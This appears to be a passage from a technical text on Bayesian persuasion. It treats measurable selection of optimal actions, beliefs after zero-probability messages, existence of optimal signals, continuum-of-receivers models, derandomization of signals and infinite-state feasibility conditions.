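This proof picks the better of two options in each state, and many optimal rules similarly recommend the action with the highest score. The two options tie only at 0.4, a single state with probability zero. Ties matter more when they cover many states. If a second action always gave both parties the same payoffs as acting, "pick any best action in each state" would let the sender recommend one of the two on the set X and the other elsewhere. Every choice would be optimal, but the rule would not be measurable.

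With finitely many actions, the receiver can number them and always take the lowest-numbered optimal action. The set of states where she takes a given action is then defined by finitely many comparisons of measurable functions, so it has a probability.

With infinitely many actions, the usual tool is the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem. It provides a measurable function that picks a best action in every state, under three conditions:

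- the actions belong to a complete separable metric space, such as the real line;
- the best actions in each state form a non-empty closed set;
- for every open set of actions, the states where at least one best action lies in that set form a measurable set.

All three hold if the set of actions is compact and the score is continuous in the action and measurable in the state. The von Neumann–Aumann theorem, which *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem* (2017) uses for decision rules, requires only that the set of permitted state-action pairs be measurable. The resulting function may fail to pick a permitted action on a set of states with probability zero, unless the prior assigns a probability to every subset of a probability-zero set.

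The same problem arises when a proof chooses a signal separately for each belief. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) studies a sender who can't rely on the receiver to break ties in her favour. At each belief where he is indifferent, she gives him a little more information where possible. There may be infinitely many such beliefs, so the proof uses a selection theorem to combine the extra information into a single signal.

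### Beliefs after messages of probability zero

A receiver who chooses a number may get any of infinitely many recommendations, each with probability zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero.

Suppose the state s is uniform on [0, 1] and the receiver wants to match it under quadratic loss. The sender reports m = s + 1/4 when the state is below 1/2 and m = s − 1/4 when it is above. Then m is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, and given m, the state is either m − 1/4 or m + 1/4. By symmetry the receiver should consider the two equally likely, so his posterior mean is m.

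A regular conditional probability assigns each message a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, in a way that varies measurably with the message. For any set of messages and any set of states, integrating over the messages the probability that their beliefs give to the set of states must yield the joint probability of the two sets. Lipnowski and colleagues use this condition in place of Bayes' rule. A regular conditional probability exists if the states form a complete separable metric space.

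We should define a whole conditional distribution over states for each message. If we define the conditional probability of one set of states at a time, each definition may fail at some messages with total probability zero. There are uncountably many sets of states, so these exceptions could together cover every message.

Even a regular conditional probability does not determine the receiver's belief after each individual message. He could believe after m = 0.5 that the state is certainly 0, and the averages would not change. Obedience can therefore be required only for almost every recommendation, that is, all except a set with probability zero. Each recommendation must also be compared with uncountably many alternatives. If the receiver's payoff is continuous in his action, checking a countable list of alternatives, such as the rational numbers, is enough, so the exceptions still have probability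 zero in total.

When the convex order holds, Strassen's theorem gives a joint distribution of messages and states, and the regular conditional probability of the message given the state is the signal. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) also uses regular conditional probabilities, under the name of the disintegration theorem, but in the other direction, to recover the distribution of posteriors from a signal that may send infinitely many messages. It considers problems with finitely many states and shows that, with N states and K constraints beyond Bayes' rule, the sender never needs more than N + K different posteriors.

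### When an optimum exists

A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, so applying this result to action probabilities requires a definition of convergence for them.

Suppose the nth rule divides the states in [0, 1] into 2n equal intervals and recommends action in every second one. As n grows, the recommendation in a given state may keep switching, so the rules don't converge state by state. But the share of any fixed interval where the rule recommends action approaches 1/2, and in this sense the rules converge to one that recommends action with probability 1/2 in every state.

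Let q be the probability of the action in each state. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, every sequence of measurable functions between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges weak-* to another such function, meaning that its integral against any integrable function converges. The obedience constraint requires a weighted integral of q to be at least some threshold, so it still holds in the limit. The sender's payoff is also a weighted integral of q, so a best rule exists. The limit of deterministic rules may be random, so the existence proof should allow random rules even if the best rule turns out to be deterministic.

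If the receiver refuses when he is indifferent, the constraint becomes strict, and a limit of signals that satisfy it may violate it. In the example, recommending action in states from 0.41 upward gives a mean of 0.705 and a frequency of 0.59. Starting from 0.401 raises the frequency to 0.599. By the earlier bound, a frequency of 0.6 requires a mean of exactly 0.7 after "act", and the receiver refuses at that mean. The sender can get as close to 0.6 as she likes but can't reach it, so no signal is optimal.

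*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives the standard conditions for general payoffs. The states form a compact metric space, and the sender's payoff is upper semicontinuous in the receiver's belief, meaning that the payoff at a belief can be above its limit along nearby beliefs but never below it. In the example, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a mean of 0.7, and breaking ties in the sender's favour makes the payoff 1 at exactly 0.7.

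Unfavourable tie-breaking can greatly reduce the payoff the sender can achieve, as well as prevent a maximum from existing. Lipnowski and colleagues modify the courtroom example so that the judge can punish a guilty defendant with life in prison or death. He is indifferent between the sentences, but the prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, her usual signal gives her 0.5. If he breaks them against her, the same signal gives her −0.5, and she does best to reveal nothing and get 0. Stronger evidence can't help, because he is indifferent between the sentences at every belief.

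They prove that this can't happen in a finite problem if every action that is best at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. The sender can then replace a favourable tie with slightly better information, as in the 0.7 example. In equilibrium the receiver must accept at 0.7, since otherwise the sender could always switch to a slightly better signal. The reasoning is the same as in the ultimatum game, where the responder accepts an offer of zero.

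The proof that a signal is optimal can also break down with infinitely many states. Suppose the receiver acts when his mean is at least t, where t is above 1/2. The value of slack is then 1/(1 − t), which is 10/3 for t = 0.7 and 100 for t = 0.99. For t = 1 he acts only if he is certain that the state is 1, so no signal makes him act with positive probability. In this case, a value of slack λ gives an upper bound of 1/(2λ) on the probability that he acts. We can make this bound as small as we like, but no finite λ makes it 0. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that the best such bound always equals the sender's maximum payoff, but that prices achieving it may not exist. They do exist if the sender's payoff is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in belief.

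Assuming a compact state space rules out the normal distribution. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) covers such cases by restricting the state to larger and larger compact sets and taking limits. The paper proves that an optimal deterministic policy exists under an assumption that makes the states outside these sets unimportant.

### A continuum of receivers

Models of large audiences often treat receivers as points on [0, 1]. The sender may want to tell each receiver "adopt" independently with probability 0.6, in which case we would expect exactly 60 percent of them to hear it. Such independent recommendations cannot be jointly measurable in the receiver and the random outcome.

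Let Xᵢ be 1 if receiver i hears "adopt" and 0 otherwise, and take any interval of receivers. The variance of the average of Xᵢ over the interval equals the average covariance over all pairs of receivers in it. The covariance is zero for two different receivers, and the pairs that match a receiver with itself have zero area. The variance is therefore zero, so the average is 0.6 with probability 1. With probability 1, this holds for all intervals with rational endpoints simultaneously, since there are only countably many. A measurable function whose average over every such interval is 0.6 must equal 0.6 almost everywhere, which is impossible here because Xᵢ is always 0 or 1.

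One remedy is Yeneng Sun's Fubini extension, which gives probabilities to more sets of pairs of receiver and outcome than the ordinary product does, while still letting us average over receivers and outcomes in either order. The exact law of large numbers then holds, so with probability 1, 60 percent of receivers hear "adopt". *Brownian motion on the Fubini extension space and applications* (2025) works within this extension and requires only that almost every receiver's variable be independent of almost every other's.

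The space of receivers must also be richer than usual. According to *A Mean Field Competition* (2017), Sun and Zhang proved that an extension of Lebesgue measure on the interval works, but Lebesgue measure itself doesn't. In the extension, the receivers who hear "adopt" can make up 60 percent of every subinterval, which no Lebesgue measurable set can do.

In persuasion, the recommendations are independent only conditional on the state, because the state affects everyone. *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies* (2014) covers this combination of common and individual uncertainty. For example, if each receiver hears "adopt" with probability 1 in the good state and 0.6 in the bad state, the share of receivers who hear it is 1 in the good state and 0.6 in the bad state.

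The other remedy changes the integral. Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, define the aggregate without looking at individual outcomes. The Pettis integral of the Xᵢ is the random variable A for which, for every random variable Y with a finite variance,

E[YA] = ∫ E[YXᵢ] di.

The integral A exists if the receivers' means and standard deviations are integrable and each receiver's covariance with the others is a measurable function. In the example, every receiver's mean is 0.6, and the covariance is 0.24 for i = j and 0 otherwise, so the integral exists. The variance of A is the average covariance, which is zero, so A = 0.6. The integral doesn't describe which receivers adopt in a given outcome, so it suits a sender who cares only about total adoption.

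Miyashita and Ui use the integral to turn a design problem with infinitely many receivers into one about means and covariances. Suppose each receiver chooses the number he expects θ + rA to equal, where θ is the state, with mean 0 and variance 1, and A is the average action. If r = −3, receivers want to act less when others act more. A designer who wants actions to vary as much as possible can use the obedience condition, averaged over receivers:

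average variance of actions = r Var(A) + Cov(A, θ).

The covariance is at most σ, the standard deviation of A, so the right-hand side is at most σ − 3σ². This is largest at σ = 1/6, where it equals 1/12. The designer reaches this bound by fully informing a third of the receivers and telling the others nothing. The informed receivers choose θ/2 and the others choose 0, so A = θ/6. If she informed everyone, they would all choose θ/4, and the variance would be only 1/16. Miyashita and Ui prove more generally that, in symmetric games of this kind, a designer who cares only about means and covariances can do no better than such targeted disclosure.

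Often the sender doesn't need independent recommendations. She can place the receivers on a circle of length 1, spin a pointer, and recommend adoption to everyone on the arc of length 0.6 that starts where the pointer stops. Each receiver then hears "adopt" with probability 0.6, the share who hear it is always 60 percent, and the rule is jointly measurable.

### Removing the random number

With infinitely many states, the state can often replace the random number. Suppose the sender in the 0.7 example recommends acting with probability s² in state s. The receiver then acts with probability 1/3, and the mean state after an "act" recommendation is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. A sender who recommends acting exactly when the state is between 7/12 and 11/12 gets the same frequency and mean without randomizing.

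Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved the general result in 1951. Suppose a rule has finitely many messages, and there are finitely many finite measures on the states, none with an atom (a piece of positive weight that can't be split into smaller pieces of positive weight). Then some deterministic rule gives each message the same total weight as the original rule does under every measure. For persuasion, the measures are the prior and the prior multiplied by each party's payoff from each action. The deterministic rule therefore preserves the action frequencies, both parties' payoffs and obedience.

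The theorem rests on Lyapunov's result that the lists of weights that sets can have under finitely many atomless measures form a convex set. In the example, the two weights of a set are its length ℓ and the integral of s over it, which we can call k. The possible pairs satisfy

ℓ²/2 ≤ k ≤ ℓ − ℓ²/2,

where the lower limit comes from the lowest states and the upper limit from the highest. For any pair between them, the interval of length ℓ centred at k/ℓ has the required weights.

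Zeng's *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms* gives the courtroom as a case where the theorem fails, because it has only two states. The prosecutor can't send "convict" for 3/7 of innocent defendants without a way to tell them apart. If births are spread evenly over the day and the judge doesn't know the defendant's time of birth, the prosecutor could send "convict" for the innocent defendants born in the first 3/7 of the day.

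The receivers must not know the detail that replaces the random number. In another of Zeng's examples, two receivers both know the state s, which is uniform on [0, 1], and each chooses L or R. Each gets 6s if both choose L and 0 if both choose R. If they choose differently, the one who chooses L gets s and the other gets 8s. The sender wants to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The best rule recommends L to both with probability 0.2 and each of the two unequal pairs with probability 0.4, for an expected total of 9.6s. A receiver who is told L doesn't know what the other was told, and he is indifferent between L and R. Under a deterministic rule he would know the other's recommendation, because he knows the state, and the total could be at most 9s.

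### Infinitely many receiver types

A signal or menu for a privately informed receiver must preserve the payoff of every type. Infinitely many types can give infinitely many measures, for which Lyapunov's result fails.

Suppose the state and the type t are both uniform on [0, 1], and the receiver gets 1 if he acts when s ≥ t or doesn't act when s < t. The signal recommends action with probability 0.8 in states above 1/2 and 0.2 in states below. Types between about 0.31 and 0.69 follow it. If q(s) is the probability of a recommendation to act, type t's payoff from obeying is

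∫ q(s) ds over states above t + ∫ (1 − q(s)) ds over states below t,

and its slope in t is 1 − 2q(t). Under the given signal, the slope is 0.6 for types below 1/2 and −0.6 for types above. Under a deterministic signal, q is 0 or 1, so the slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere. No deterministic signal can therefore give all these types the payoffs they had.

Zeng shows that this is no obstacle if payoffs are pseudo-separable. A payoff is pseudo-separable if it is a finite sum of products, where one factor depends on the state and the action and the other on the type and the action. A receiver who gains s − t by acting is an example, since every type's payoff depends only on the pair (ℓ, k). If the state is also atomless and there are finitely many actions and messages, every menu has a deterministic equivalent that preserves all equilibria and payoffs.

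The deterministic signals must also vary measurably with the type the receiver reports. If we chose a signal separately for each report, the menu might not be measurable, so Zeng uses a selection theorem by Jean-François Mertens to choose the signals measurably. In the uniform case, the formula for the interval already gives measurable endpoints.

Zeng then solves a problem in which the state is uniform, the density of types is 20t³(1 − t), and the sender gets s whenever the receiver acts. The designer chooses ℓ and k for each type, subject to the limits above and the receiver's incentive to report truthfully. The best menu is a single signal that reveals states below about 0.75 and pools the rest. It gives the sender 0.2644, compared with 0.2619 under full disclosure and 0.094 with no information.

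### The feasibility conditions with infinitely many states

The main feasibility theorems have infinite versions, each with its own assumptions.

For two actions, the condition on correct-action probabilities is the same, with integrals in place of sums. The probabilities must be measurable in the state, and the average absolute value of the receiver's gain from acting must be finite. In the 0.7 example, G is 0.045 and B is 0.245. The receiver chooses correctly in states below 0.4 and above 0.7, where the stakes add up to 0.2 + 0.045 = 0.245. This equals B, so the condition holds with equality.

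If there are finitely many actions, the states form a compact metric space, and the receiver's payoffs are continuous in the state, then action frequencies are feasible exactly when they pass the test for every continuous bet. In general no finite list of bets is enough, as the curved boundary for a uniform prior showed.

With a continuum of actions, Doval and colleagues assume that states and actions both lie in compact intervals. They also assume that an action is best exactly when the receiver's expected marginal payoff d(a, s) from raising it is zero. A distribution ν of actions is then feasible exactly when, for every bet c in a certain family,

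∫ h(a) dν(a) ≥ ∫ c(s) dp(s),

where p is the prior and h(a) is again the most that the bet is worth at any belief for which action a is best. A 1965 theorem of Strassen's gives the same test for all continuous bets. Doval and colleagues show that it is enough to use bets of the form

c(s) = the lowest value over all a of [b(a) + λ(a)d(a, s)],

where b and λ are functions of the action.

Under quadratic loss, d is linear in the state, so every such bet is concave. Action a is best at the beliefs with mean a, where a concave bet has an expected value of at most c(a). The test therefore requires every concave function to have at least as high an average under ν as under the prior, which is the convex order again. The convex order requires only that the prior on the real line have a finite mean. If the receiver responds to several averages at once, Dworczak and Kolotilin use a compact state space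 and require the averaged quantities to be continuous in the state.

Border's theorem also covers a continuum of types. Let W(t) be the probability that the sender recommends an option, given its type t, when there are n identical independent options. If W is measurable and its average is 1/n, some rule produces it exactly when, for every c,

n E[W counted only when W ≥ c] ≤ 1 − P(W < c)ⁿ.

If types are uniform on [0, 1] and the sender always recommends the option with the highest type, then W(t) = tⁿ⁻¹, and the two sides are equal for every c between 0 and 1.
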